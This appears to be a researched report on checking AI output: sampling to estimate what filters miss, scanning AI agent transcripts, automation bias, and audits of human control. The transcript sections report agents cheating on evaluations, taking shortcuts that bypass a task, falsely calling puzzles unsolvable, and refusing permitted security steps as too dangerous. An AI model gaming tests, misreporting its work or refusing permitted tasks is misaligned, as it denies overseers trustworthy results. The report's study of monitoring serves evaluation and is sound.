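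The translation exposed mistakes in the published proof. Most were minor, such as misprints and errors in tables, but 34 departures from the published record were more serious. The most substantial involved the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different one. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the proof was wrong but the theorem is true. An ordinary finding can also be true when the evidence cited for it is wrong. Borek might still have missed the payment even if the newspaper article about Borek turned out not to exist.

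### What people still have to confirm

The kernel can accept a proof even if the statement in Lean isn't the intended one. The classification states that every finite simple group belongs to one of several infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions, the sporadic groups. If someone carelessly defined a sporadic group as any finite simple group outside the families, the theorem would be true by definition, and the kernel would accept a proof of a few lines. A mathematician therefore has to read the final statement and the definitions it uses, which is far less work than reading the proof.

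Someone also has to check the axioms, the statements that the proof takes for granted. A 2019 project stated the classification of finite simple groups in Lean without proving it. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) explains that the project allowed an axiom under which any statement counts as true. The project deliberately and openly used this axiom to leave out proofs, since the aim was only to state the theorem precisely. In a supposedly finished proof, the same axiom would make the kernel's approval worthless.

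Links to the original text make the comparison easier. In November 2026, Axiom also translated the Stacks Project, a reference work of about 7,500 pages on algebraic geometry, into Lean. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, permanent tags connect every Lean declaration to the passage it came from, so a mathematician can open the two side by side.

Even a valid proof of the right statement may leave readers unsure why the statement matters. The classification of finite simple groups is useful because its list is complete, so a mathematician can prove something about all of these groups by working through the families and the exceptions. A proof assistant's kernel checks only whether a proof is valid, so its approval doesn't show whether the theorem is useful.

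### Why most analytic claims can't be proved

A proof shows that a conclusion follows from definitions and axioms, but most of an analyst's uncertainty is about which definitions to use and what the facts are. There is no agreed definition of a "supplier in trouble", and any exact definition the team adopted would probably exclude some suppliers that worry the team and include others that don't. The evidence is also incomplete, and some of it comes from people with reasons to mislead. A proof can't establish whether Borek paid its lender in September, because that depends on what happened at a bank.

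The team can still leave the purely formal parts of a finding to a program. If the team defines a late delivery as one that arrives after the agreed date, the program can establish beyond reasonable doubt that the records contain 14 of them. It can also flag impossible entries, such as a delivery that arrived before Borek sent it. But if a warehouse worker typed the wrong month, the program will count correctly from a false record, and somebody may have to phone the warehouse to discover the mistake.

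## Estimating what the filter missed

When the supplier team's analysts check the 232 findings that the filter keeps, they learn that 36 matter, which gives them the filter's precision. They would find the same 36 whether the filter had discarded four important findings or four hundred. Even thorough checks of the kept findings therefore can't reveal the filter's recall, which also depends on how many important findings are among the 1,768 that nobody has read.

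### A random sample of the discarded findings

To estimate recall, the team has to read some of what the filter discards. A program picks discarded findings at random, and people decide which of them matter. If 1% of the sample matters, roughly 1% of all discarded findings probably matter too.

This works only if the selection is random. Analysts who browse the pile will stop at findings that look interesting, and those may be more important than the rest. The most unusual findings in each group on a map are a good place to look for surprises, but the team can't use them to estimate what the whole pile contains.

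The people who label the sample shouldn't know which findings the filter rejected. An analyst who knows may dismiss those findings more quickly, much as people in the CSIRO experiment accepted wrong answers that came with a model's explanation. Checking the 232 flagged findings takes the supplier team 58 hours, which leaves 67 hours in the week, enough to check 268 discarded findings at 15 minutes each. The team can shuffle all 500 into one list and remove the scores. The drawback is that the most likely findings no longer come first, so a team with urgent deadlines might read the twenty with the highest scores before it shuffles the rest.

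The estimate applies only to the filter and the material the team tested. If the team changes the model or the rubric, or adds a news archive, it needs a new sample.

### Elusion tests in legal document review

Lawyers use the same method. In a large lawsuit, one side may have to search millions of emails and hand over the relevant ones, and software often does much of the sorting. Before relying on the result, the lawyers can read a random sample of the documents the software set aside as irrelevant. They call this an elusion test, and the elusion rate is the share of those set-aside documents that are actually relevant.

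For the supplier team's filter, the true elusion rate is 4 ÷ 1,768, or about 0.2%. But an elusion rate can be low even when a filter is useless. A filter that discarded all 2,000 findings would have an elusion rate of only 2%, the base rate. Its seller could truthfully claim that 98% of the discarded findings didn't matter, even though its recall would be zero. The team should therefore convert the rate into a number of missed findings and calculate recall from that.

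### What a clean sample can prove

If the team checks its 268 discarded findings and none of them matters, the filter may still have missed important ones among the other 1,500. By the rule of three, if a random sample of n items contains no cases of something, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is at most about 3 ÷ n.

The rule follows from a short calculation. If a share p of the discarded findings matters, the chance that n random ones all turn out not to matter is (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which such a clean sample would happen only 5% of the time, so

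(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n.

For 268 findings, the limit is 3 ÷ 268, or 1.1%. In the whole pile of 1,768, that is about 20 missed findings. The filter found 36, so its recall could be as low as 36 ÷ 56, or 64%. The rule slightly overestimates the limit here because it is meant for a pile far larger than the sample, and the team has read a good part of this one. The exact limit is 18 missed findings, which would put recall at 67%.

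The filter in the example actually misses four. The chance that none of the four is in the sample is

(1,500 ÷ 1,768) × (1,499 ÷ 1,767) × (1,498 ÷ 1,766) × (1,497 ÷ 1,765),

or about 52%. The team would therefore see a clean sample about every other week, although the filter loses one important finding in ten. The table shows the most likely results when the filter really misses four. For samples with one or two important findings, the 3 in the rule becomes 4.7 or 6.3.

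| Important findings in the sample | How often this happens | Estimated misses | Estimated recall | Recall could be as low as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52% | 0 | 100% | 64% |
| 1 | 37% | 7 | 85% | 53% |
| 2 | 10% | 13 | 73% | 46% |

The estimates jump because each finding in the sample stands for 6.6 in the pile, and none of the estimates equals the true recall of 90%. A manager who compared the filter's estimated recall from week to week would mostly see random variation.

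A sample of this size can detect a very poor filter. If the filter had missed 40 important findings, a clean sample would occur less than once in 500 weeks. Proving that a filter is good takes far more work. To show with 95% confidence that the filter missed no more than four, the team would have to check about 800 discarded findings and find no important ones. That would take 200 hours, and if the filter had missed four, the team would probably find at least one of them.

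Combining samples from several weeks gives a tighter estimate, as long as neither the filter nor the material has changed. Four clean samples total 1,072 findings, which lowers the limit to 0.28%, or about five misses a week, and raises the lowest plausible recall to 88%. But if there were four real misses a week, the team would have only about a 7% chance of getting four clean samples in a row.

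All these figures assume that the analysts recognise every important finding they read. If they recognise only 80% of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (268 × 0.8), or 1.4%, which allows about 25 misses. Wrongly calling unimportant findings important can do more harm. An analyst who does this with 1% of them will report two or three false misses in the sample, which the team will scale up to about 18. A colleague should therefore check every apparent miss before the team counts it.

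The team might do better to look at more findings less carefully. At two minutes each, the analysts could look at all 1,768 in 59 hours. Even if they caught only half of the important ones, they would expect to find two of the four, compared with 0.6 from fully checking 268. The quick look is clearly better for finding misses but worse for estimating how many there are, because the team doesn't know what share it catches. To find out, the team would have to fully check a random sample of the findings that the quick look rejected.

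### Sampling more where misses are likely

With a simple random sample, analysts spend most of their time on findings that are almost certainly unimportant. In stratified sampling, the team divides the discarded findings into groups, called strata, and samples some groups more heavily. The model judge's scores are a natural way to divide them. In the example, three of the 258 discarded findings that scored just below the threshold matter, compared with only one of the other 1,510.

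If the team checks 134 findings from each group, again 268 in all, it has a 90% chance of finding at least one of the four misses, compared with 48% for a simple random sample.

However, the team can no longer give every finding in its sample the same weight. It has checked about half of the near misses, so each one in the sample stands for 258 ÷ 134, or 1.9 findings. Each low-scoring finding in the sample stands for 1,510 ÷ 134, or 11.3. If the sample contains two important near misses and no important low-scoring findings, the team would estimate that the filter missed 2 × 1.9, or about four, important findings. Without these weights, it would calculate 2 ÷ 268 × 1,768 and report 13.

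Stratified sampling also gives a weaker guarantee when the sample contains no misses. With only 134 low-scoring findings checked, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 34 misses in that group alone, compared with 20 in the whole pile for the simple random sample. Sampling the near misses heavily suits a team that wants to find and repair its filter's mistakes, but a team that has to vouch for the filter also needs to read many of the low-scoring findings.

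### Transcripts of AI agents

People who evaluate AI agents have a harder version of this problem. An agent works through a task over many steps, and its transcript records every message, command and result. According to the research group Transluce, a single transcript can have hundreds of thousands of tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. At a typical three-quarters of a word per token, 300,000 tokens would take about 15 hours to read. The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes an analysis of 6,390 transcripts, many of which would fill dozens of pages.

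Evaluators read transcripts because a test score can be wrong for reasons that aren't visible in the score. An agent may fail because the test computer lacks a program it needs, or pass because it found the answer in a file. Transluce found that some software packages were missing from InterCode, a set of tasks for assessing hacking ability. Adding them raised the success rate of GPT-4o, an older model, from 68.6% to 78%.

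*Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), warns that spot checks may miss rare behaviour such as cheating. If an agent cheats in one run out of 200, a person who reads 50 random transcripts has a 78% chance of seeing no cheating. Evaluators therefore use language models to read every transcript and flag suspicious ones, but they still need to find out what the models miss.

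Transluce built a tool called Docent for this work, and Transluce's *Analysis Plans* explains how it now operates. A user asks a coding agent a question, such as why a model fails at a certain task, and the agent writes a short program called an analysis plan. Some steps are ordinary database queries, such as selecting the failed runs. In other steps, a language model reads each selected transcript and answers a question about it, and a further step can group the answers. The user can inspect the plan and require their approval before each reading step runs.

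The plan also shows how the program chose its transcripts. In Transluce's own example, a step named "Sample 100 transcripts" takes the first 100 in order of their identifiers. That is fine for exploring, but it is a random sample only if the identifiers are random. Anyone estimating how common a behaviour is should check whether they are.

The UK AI Security Institute developed Inspect Scout, a free tool for analysing transcripts, with the software group Meridian Labs. The institute's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes the tool's basic unit, the scanner, as a function that takes part of a transcript and returns a result. A scanner may search for a phrase or ask a language model a question. Ready-made scanners look for refusals, failed commands and signs that a model knows it is being tested. Scout can run them on thousands of transcripts in parallel.

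Scout can also compare a scanner's results with human labels. Meridian Labs' *Validation* describes a procedure in which users look through their transcripts and pick good examples to label. Meridian Labs presents the resulting score as a rough guide to whether a prompt change has helped. The score doesn't estimate recall, because the examples people pick are likely to be clearer than the cases a scanner misses.

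### Seven steps for analysing transcripts

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (2026) describes a more complete procedure. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and several other organisations, collected what evaluators already do. They acknowledge that much of that practice rests on informal experience. They illustrate the procedure with a test in which agents attempted each of 40 computer security puzzles ten times.

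Dubois and colleagues begin by defining the purpose of the analysis, which in this case was to find out whether anything had invalidated the test results. They then organise the transcripts in a database and remove incomplete runs. Next, people read some of the transcripts, a step they say is tempting to rush or skip. They suggest including suspiciously short successes, runs that hit a limit, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

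Reading the agents' output suggested that they had scored lower than expected because some had declined to carry out important steps, often because they considered them too dangerous. A search for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry" found a few of these refusals but missed others, because models word their refusals in many ways.

In the fourth step, researchers turn their broad question into one about specific signals. Dubois and colleagues asked whether refusals explained the failures, and their signals included open refusals and attempts to avoid the task. In the fifth step, researchers build the scanner, which in this case used four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. On a trial run, the scanner sometimes continued the security puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so they clarified its instructions. They also recommend asking a scanner to explain its judgement before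 grading and to cite the messages it relied on, since scanners sometimes report things that aren't in the transcript.

The sixth step is validation. People label a set of transcripts that covers every category and the uncertain cases, ideally without seeing the scanner's results. If the scanner reports only positive cases, the set must include transcripts it did not flag. Anyone who changes the scanner's model must validate the whole setup again.

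In the example, one researcher labelled the transcripts, and on 400 of them a scanner chose the right category 99% of the time. Some of the errors involved agents that had given up and claimed that the puzzle was unsolvable, so the researchers added this to the definition of an indirect refusal and compared the scanner with the labels again. A new set of transcripts would have been a fairer test of the changed definition. Refusals are also relatively easy to recognise, so the scanner may be less accurate on subtler behaviour.

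In the last step, researchers use the results to act on individual cases, for example by repeating runs in which a model refused, or to study patterns statistically.

CAISI starts with "overzealous" scanners, such as ones that flag every internet search, and narrows the criteria after people have reviewed the results. It works in this order because reviewers can remove false alarms but never see what a scanner doesn't flag.

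### Automated scanners compared with people

A test from July 2026 shows how much a scanner can miss when the judgement is harder. In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) built scanners for four flaws that make test results misleading: the answer is available to the agent, a necessary tool is broken, the answer is easy to guess, or the instructions don't make clear what form the answer should take.

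One task in the benchmark CORE-Bench required an agent to run three programs and report the labels on the resulting chart. The agent read the labels from the code that draws the chart and never ran the programs. A scanner flagged this, and a person gave it the highest severity grade.

Mohl and colleagues developed the scanners on one set of transcripts, then stopped changing them and tested them on another. They ran each scanner with two models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Because flaws were rare, they used a stratified sample for human grading, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark. Five people graded transcripts from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that affected whether the agent passed). Mohl and colleagues then reweighted the results to account for the stratified sampling.

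Each cell in the table gives recall, then precision, counting a grade of 2 or 3 as a flaw. The last two columns combine the two models' grades, one by taking the higher grade and the other by averaging them and rounding down.

| Flaw | GPT-5.4 | Sonnet 4.6 | Higher grade | Rounded-down average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer available to the agent | 70% / 39% | 42% / 62% | 75% / 37% | 39% / 64% |
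| Task easy to guess | 93% / 62% | 44% / 69% | 93% / 58% | 52% / 79% |
| Unclear answer format | 25% / 37% | 45% / 31% | 61% / 30% | 15% / 40% |
| Broken tools | 74% / 16% | 17% / 12% | 78% / 15% | 10% / 17% |

Reweighting lowered the estimated recall of the GPT-5.4 scanner for unclear answer formats from 70% to 25%, with a plausible range from 13% to 51%. People found 20 flaws of this kind in the transcripts they graded, and the scanner had flagged 14 of them. But they had graded only a small share of the many unflagged transcripts, so reweighting counted some of the six misses many times over.

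Mohl and colleagues also measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It penalises large differences in grade more than small ones. GPT-5.4 scored between 0.33 and 0.75, and Sonnet 4.6 between 0.15 and 0.65. A scanner can score well on this measure and still miss most flaws, so recall has to be estimated separately. The GPT-5.4 scanner for answer formats scored 0.74, one of the best results, but missed about three-quarters of the flaws.

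The Sonnet 4.6 scanner for broken tools could hardly tell flawed transcripts from sound ones. It flagged 17% of the transcripts with this flaw and 8% of those without it, a difference that could easily be chance, since people had found only ten such flaws. Its verdicts were still right 87% of the time because the flaw was rare, but a scanner that never flagged anything would have been right more often.

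Broken tools may have been the hardest flaw to judge because commands often fail for ordinary reasons. CORE-Bench, by design, leaves software for the agent to install, so an error message there may be part of the test. The scanners also had trouble with unfamiliar material. In a benchmark of customer service conversations, GPT-5.4 mistook ordinary remarks for leaked answers. Mohl and colleagues' development transcripts contained no such conversations, which shows why a team should take a new sample when its material changes.

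Taking the higher of the two grades caught at least as many flaws as the better model alone. The gain was largest for unclear answer formats, where recall rose from 45% to 61%. It also raised more false alarms. For broken tools, people would have to read six or seven flagged transcripts to find one real flaw. Using the rounded-down average instead usually raised precision but missed many real flaws.

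Running the same model again adds less than running a different one. When GPT-5.4 scanned twice for transcripts in which the answer was available to the agent, the two runs had an agreement score of 0.74. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 had an agreement score of only 0.18 when scanning for broken tools. The comparison is rough because the flaws and transcripts differed, but a second run will probably repeat many of the first run's mistakes. Different models also share some mistakes. In the development set, both models missed 12 of the 32 available-answer cases that people found. A team that uses several models as judges therefore still has to check a sample of the transcripts they all discard.

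The scanners were more reliable for judging a benchmark as a whole. Wherever people confirmed that a benchmark had a certain type of flaw, the scanners had flagged that type unusually often, and people rarely found flaws in benchmarks with few flags. An evaluator can reasonably use the scanners to decide which benchmark to examine next and have people confirm the flaws.

Mohl and colleagues also calculated how many transcripts someone must read without finding a particular flaw to be 95% confident that fewer than 5% have it. The answer is 59 if the reader never misses the flaw, about 75 if the reader catches 80% of cases, and about 120 for a scanner that catches half. Measuring a scanner's recall takes much more work. They recommend using about 100 confirmed cases of a flaw, which gives a margin of roughly 8.5 percentage points if the true recall is 85%. Their own test had far fewer for every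 flaw. The supplier team would have to check about 5,000 random findings to collect 100 that matter, which would take all its analysts ten weeks.

Planting artificial cases takes less work, but it can overstate how well a scanner detects real ones. During development, Mohl and colleagues gave some agents the correct answer in advance. Many did the task without using it and left little trace of having it. When the researchers told agents to reveal that they had the answer, the scanners almost always detected it, but real cheating is seldom so obvious.

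### When the human graders disagree

These recall figures treat the human grades as correct, which they may not be. The transcripts were long and full of code, so people probably overlooked some flaws. If the scanners overlooked the same ones, their true recall is lower than the table shows. In the final test, the graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The evidence for this is mixed. Graders could not see scanner output in the development set, and there GPT-5.4 caught 53% of the cases with an available answer, against 70% in the final test. But Sonnet 4.6 caught slightly more in the development set than in the final test.

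The graders often disagreed because some cases were ambiguous. In one security test, an agent broke into a program with a secret key that it seemed to have memorized in training. This could be a flaw in the test or a legitimate use of public knowledge, and neither the person nor the scanners could classify it with confidence. The graders discussed such cases until they reached a consensus. Mohl and colleagues don't report how often two people agreed before discussion, so it is hard to know how well a scanner could have done. If two careful people agree on only 80% of cases, a scanner that agrees with one of them on 80% is doing as well as a person.

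Dubois and colleagues recommend one careful grader for factual questions, such as whether a command succeeded, and several for questions of judgement. The graders should work separately at first, because their disagreements show which parts of the rubric are unclear. A majority vote can then settle the label.

Whether a supplier's problem "matters" is also a judgement, and in a small sample one disputed label can change the result. If one analyst thinks a discarded report about a supplier's new owner matters and another doesn't, the estimate for the week is seven misses by the first analyst's label and none by the second's. A second analyst can label only the important and doubtful findings, along with a few of the others. This takes less time than having two analysts label the whole sample, which would leave time for only 134 findings instead of 268. If the two still disagree, the team can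 report both estimates and ask the head of purchasing, who will use the briefing, whether they want to know about a change of owner.

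## Testing whether reviewers still decide the result

An analyst can have the documents, the time and the right to reject a finding, and still approve nearly everything the model suggests. The calculations for the supplier team mostly assume that its analysts recognise all 36 important findings the filter keeps, but any they overlook are lost, just like those the filter discards.

### Why competent people approve wrong output

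Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026). People make errors of commission when they follow wrong advice, for example by copying a false report of a missed payment into a briefing. They make errors of omission when they miss a problem that the machine didn't flag, such as a fire that a letter mentions but a model's summary leaves out.

An experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, measured errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists graded 50 mammograms and saw suggested grades that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. On those 12, the accuracy of inexperienced radiologists fell from 80% to 20%, and that of very experienced ones from 82% to 46%. The suggestions didn't come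 from a real AI system, and a working one might be wrong less often, so a manager can't apply these percentages to other work.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and whether people have to answer for the result. People can also trust AI too little. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the US Military Academy and in the general public both rejected correct advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. An analyst who rejects everything would get a perfect score on a test that counts only the errors people accept.

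### Rare targets

People also miss things simply because those things are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched for targets in a simulated baggage check. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed rose from 7% to 30%.

Experts also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's screening service over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half of them showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in that session.

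One cause seems to be that people stop searching sooner when they rarely find anything, and another is boredom. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributed most of the misses in an experiment with 60 people to drifting attention. Research on vigilance, such as watching a screen for a rare signal, has also found that people get worse at detecting signals the longer they watch. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that the signals in those experiments were brief, whereas radiologists can look at an image for as long as they like. An analyst's findings also stay on the screen, so radiologists are the better comparison, although reading text may differ from searching images.

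The supplier team's filter helps here because it raises the share of findings that matter from 2% to about 16%. But analysts also look for false findings, which become rarer as models improve. An analyst who sees a false finding once a month is less likely to expect the next one than an analyst who sees one every hour, much like a baggage screener who rarely sees a banned item.

### Confident programmers and hidden defects

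In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described one of the "ironies of automation". Automation takes over routine work and leaves people the hardest monitoring, noticing rare failures and stepping in, but it also takes away the practice that would have prepared them to do so. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested how well people monitor generative AI.

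Thirty-six programmers each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. The researchers arranged for the agent's first version to be correct in two tasks, visibly broken in two and silently wrong in two. The silently wrong code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement or failed in an unusual case. The instructions included a warning that the checks covered only basic functions.

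Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so more careful checking can't explain the whole difference.

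Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

A visible failure seems to have made people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, and the tasks varied greatly in difficulty, so the true gap may be smaller. The pattern fits what one person told the researchers in an earlier interview: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

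The study had no group working without AI, so it can't show how many of these defects the participants would have missed in a colleague's code. Its clearest lesson for a manager is that a reviewer's confidence is a poor guide to whether the review worked.

### What reviewers describe at work

*'Like drinking from a firehose'*, a May 2026 commentary by Tate and Yang of Victoria University of Wellington in New Zealand, describes what this job is like in ordinary organisations. They drew on an industry panel discussion they held for business students and on conversations with organisations, not on a survey or an experiment, and they don't say how many people they spoke to.

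"Creators" prompt the AI, and "reviewers", who know the subject, approve the result. Creators used to do about 80% of the work on an advanced draft, but now they do less than 20% and reviewers do the rest. A creator can produce a plausible 50-page report in 15 to 30 minutes, even on an unfamiliar subject, and the reviewer then spends hours correcting and rewriting it.

These figures are shares of the total, so they alone don't show that reviewers work longer. Suppose a report used to take a creator 40 hours and a reviewer 10. If the creator now needs half an hour and the reviewer still needs 10 hours, the reviewer's share rises from 20% to 95% with no extra work. Reviewers have more to do only if more reports arrive or each one needs more correction, and Tate and Yang describe both.

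Reviewers who can't keep up sometimes "let it go". Tate and Yang also heard of burnout, low job satisfaction and high turnover. When experts leave, their replacements may be junior staff who trust AI text more and approve it faster. Meanwhile, managers expect to need fewer people. One senior manager at a multinational wanted to cut an engineering team to a quarter of its size within 18 months.

The MIT Industrial Performance Center's *Humans in the Loop* (2026) also found a move from doing work to supervising it, in a broader study of more than twenty companies, but the quality of the new jobs varied. Some people do tedious checking, while others interpret and troubleshoot, which takes more skill and keeps them more engaged. Employers can influence which kind of job they create, so the pressures that Tate and Yang describe aren't inevitable.

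### Verification debt

Findings that reviewers don't check can end up supporting later work. In November 2026, Celik and Al-Hashimi used the term "verification debt" for the checks people still have to do before they can rely on a result. An unchecked idea creates debt only when someone stops treating it as provisional and uses it as a premise for another claim or decision.

Suppose the supplier team's briefing includes an unconfirmed claim that the foundry Borek Castings missed a debt payment. Two weeks later, an analyst cites the briefing when lowering Borek's risk rating. A month after that, the purchasing department chooses another foundry because of the rating. Nobody has asked Borek or its bank about the payment, but the claim now appears to be supported by both a briefing and a rating.

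The risk grows with the number of unchecked claims. If a decision depends on five claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and their errors are independent, the chance that all five are right is 0.95⁵, or about 77%.

Celik and Al-Hashimi suggest recording which claims depend on which others, so that when one is corrected, the claims that depend on it go back for review. They would also name a reviewer for each critical claim and set "decision gates", where the team must either finish the outstanding checks or have an accountable person explicitly accept the risk. A manager could track the number of unchecked claims, their age, the harm an error would do and how many layers of later work depend on them.

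Nobody has tested the proposal, and keeping such a record takes time. Celik and Al-Hashimi also warn that a recorded check may have been superficial. A team could therefore clear its whole debt in the record without checking anything carefully, so the manager also needs to know how good the checks are.

### Inserting findings with known answers

The most direct test is to give reviewers some findings whose correct answers the manager already knows. Airports do this with a system called Threat Image Projection, which adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. When the screener detects it, the system immediately reveals that it was a test. In the United States, screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take extra training (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*).

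The supplier team's manager could take important findings from earlier months, change the details and have a colleague mix them into the list. The colleague should add some false findings and some unimportant ones, because otherwise an analyst could get a perfect score by marking everything as important. The analysts should know that the test exists, but not which findings belong to it. Somebody must remove the test findings before the briefing goes out, and stop analysts from phoning a supplier about a debt that was made up for the test.

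The insertions should be infrequent. Inserting twenty important findings in one week would raise the share of important findings on the analysts' list from 16% to 22%, which might make the analysts more alert than usual. Inserting two a week for ten weeks would hardly change that share.

Suppose the analysts recognise 14 of the 20, or 70%. Because 20 is a small sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 46% to 88%. If their true recognition rate were below 46%, they would get 14 or more right less than 2.5% of the time. An improvement to 17 out of 20 on the next test could easily be chance. The same 70% result on 100 findings would narrow the interval to about 60–79%, but at two findings a week the test would take almost a year.

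The result changes the estimate for the whole process. The filter keeps 90% of the 40 findings that matter each week, and the analysts recognise 70% of those:

40 × 0.90 × 0.70 ≈ 25.

About 25 of the 40 therefore reach the briefing. Using the ends of the interval instead of 70% gives a range of 16 to 32. These estimates assume the inserted findings are about as hard to recognise as the real ones that pass the filter. If the manager picked memorable examples, the true number is lower.

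Each week the filter removes four important findings and the analysts overlook about 11 more. A perfect filter would add only about three findings to the briefing, because the analysts would overlook some of the four. Raising the analysts' recognition rate from 70% to 90% would add about seven. The team in this example should therefore improve its own checking before it buys a better filter.

The test may also improve the checking. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary displays. Adding 50 displays that contained a T, each followed by feedback, helped them find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, and false alarms remained rare. But in a second experiment with two different targets, the benefit for each target depended on how often the students had practised finding it. Analysts who see only test findings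 about debt may therefore get better at noticing debt but not fires.

Inserted items have not been proven to help outside the laboratory, either. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that they did not improve detection compared with double screening. A team with time to spare could therefore have a second analyst read some of the list independently. The supplier team's 67 spare hours would be enough for a second analyst to check all 232 findings.

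### Time, corrections and comparisons

The manager can also use the figures that help reveal overload, such as the time analysts spend on each finding and how many they correct. A long time on a finding proves little, because the analyst may have been on the phone. Clicks and keystrokes are even less helpful. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a silent defect spent a larger share of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking.

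A low correction rate is hard to interpret until a colleague has rechecked a random sample of findings. If the recheck suggests that 5% of findings contain an error, then by the rule of three a careful analyst has only about a 5% chance of reviewing 60 findings without correcting any. An analyst who has corrected none in 200 is almost certainly missing some errors.

The manager can also ask analysts to read a random sample of documents and write down what matters in each before they open the model's findings. *Trusting the Tool* notes that deciding first reduces over-reliance. But it may not always produce better decisions. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second.

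When reviewers record a judgement before seeing the model's answer, we can see how the answer changes their minds. Suppose an analyst revises 12 of 50 judgements after seeing the model's answers, and a thorough check shows that eight revisions were improvements and four were mistakes. The model helped the analyst overall, but the four mistakes are worth studying. If the analyst changed every judgement that differed from the model's, the first judgements had no effect on the result.

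Another test compares decisions made with and without the tool. Two analysts could assess the same suppliers from the same documents, one with the model's findings and one without, and swap roles the following week. The manager should separate the cases where the model was right from those where it was wrong, because an overall average can hide the harm done by wrong findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation with 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice made an accurate decision far more likely, while incorrect advice reduced accuracy below what people achieved without help.

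Suppose analysts are right 80% of the time on their own, 95% of the time when the model is right and 40% when it is wrong. If the model is wrong in one case out of ten, their overall accuracy with it is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 40% = 89.5%.

The tool is clearly worth having, but when it is wrong, analysts are right only half as often as they would be without it. The benefit would disappear if the model were wrong in about 27% of cases. A manager who saw only the 89.5% figure would conclude that the human check was working well.

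Finding no difference is harder to interpret. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in which some doctors received a chatbot's report on the patient. The researchers tried to identify these doctors' notes by their content and did little better than chance. They took this as strong evidence that doctors weren't simply copying the AI. That seems reasonable, but the comparison doesn't show whether the doctors weighed the report carefully or hardly used it.

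### Auditing the team

These tests also provide evidence for the four properties of meaningful human control that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues proposed. Someone outside the team should carry out the audit and look at what people have done rather than at written policies.

| Property | Evidence that the team has it | Evidence that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A stated domain of use | A dated document lists the sources, languages, questions and forbidden uses, and records show that people have turned down requests outside it | Analysts disagree about what the model covers, or use it on Polish letters that nobody has tested it on |
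| Compatible pictures of the task | Analysts can predict fairly well which of 20 sample findings the filter will keep, and they and the model apply words such as "material" in the same way | Analysts are surprised by what the filter discards, or treat a lack of findings about a supplier as good news |
| Ability, authority and responsibility that match | The coverage ratio is at least 1, analysts recognise most inserted findings, and someone has changed the filter or delayed a briefing when necessary | Analysts sign for findings they had no time to read, or need permission from the person who ordered the output before they can reject it |
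| Links to responsible people | An auditor can trace any finding, kept or discarded, to its source, its checker and the person who chose the filter's threshold, and these people know they are responsible | Nobody remembers who chose the threshold, or the person who chose it thought it was a technical detail |

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues treat each property as a matter of degree, so the audit should describe the gaps rather than give a pass or fail. The supplier team, for example, has plenty of time to review the findings its filter keeps. But its analysts recognise only about 70% of the important ones, so they can't reasonably sign a statement that the briefing includes everything that matters.

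An auditor can test the last property in an afternoon. The auditor picks three findings from an old briefing and three that the filter discarded in the same week, then asks the team to reconstruct what happened to each. If the team can do this only by asking the one person who set up the software, it has a problem, even if that person remembers everything.

### What intelligence analysts must already document

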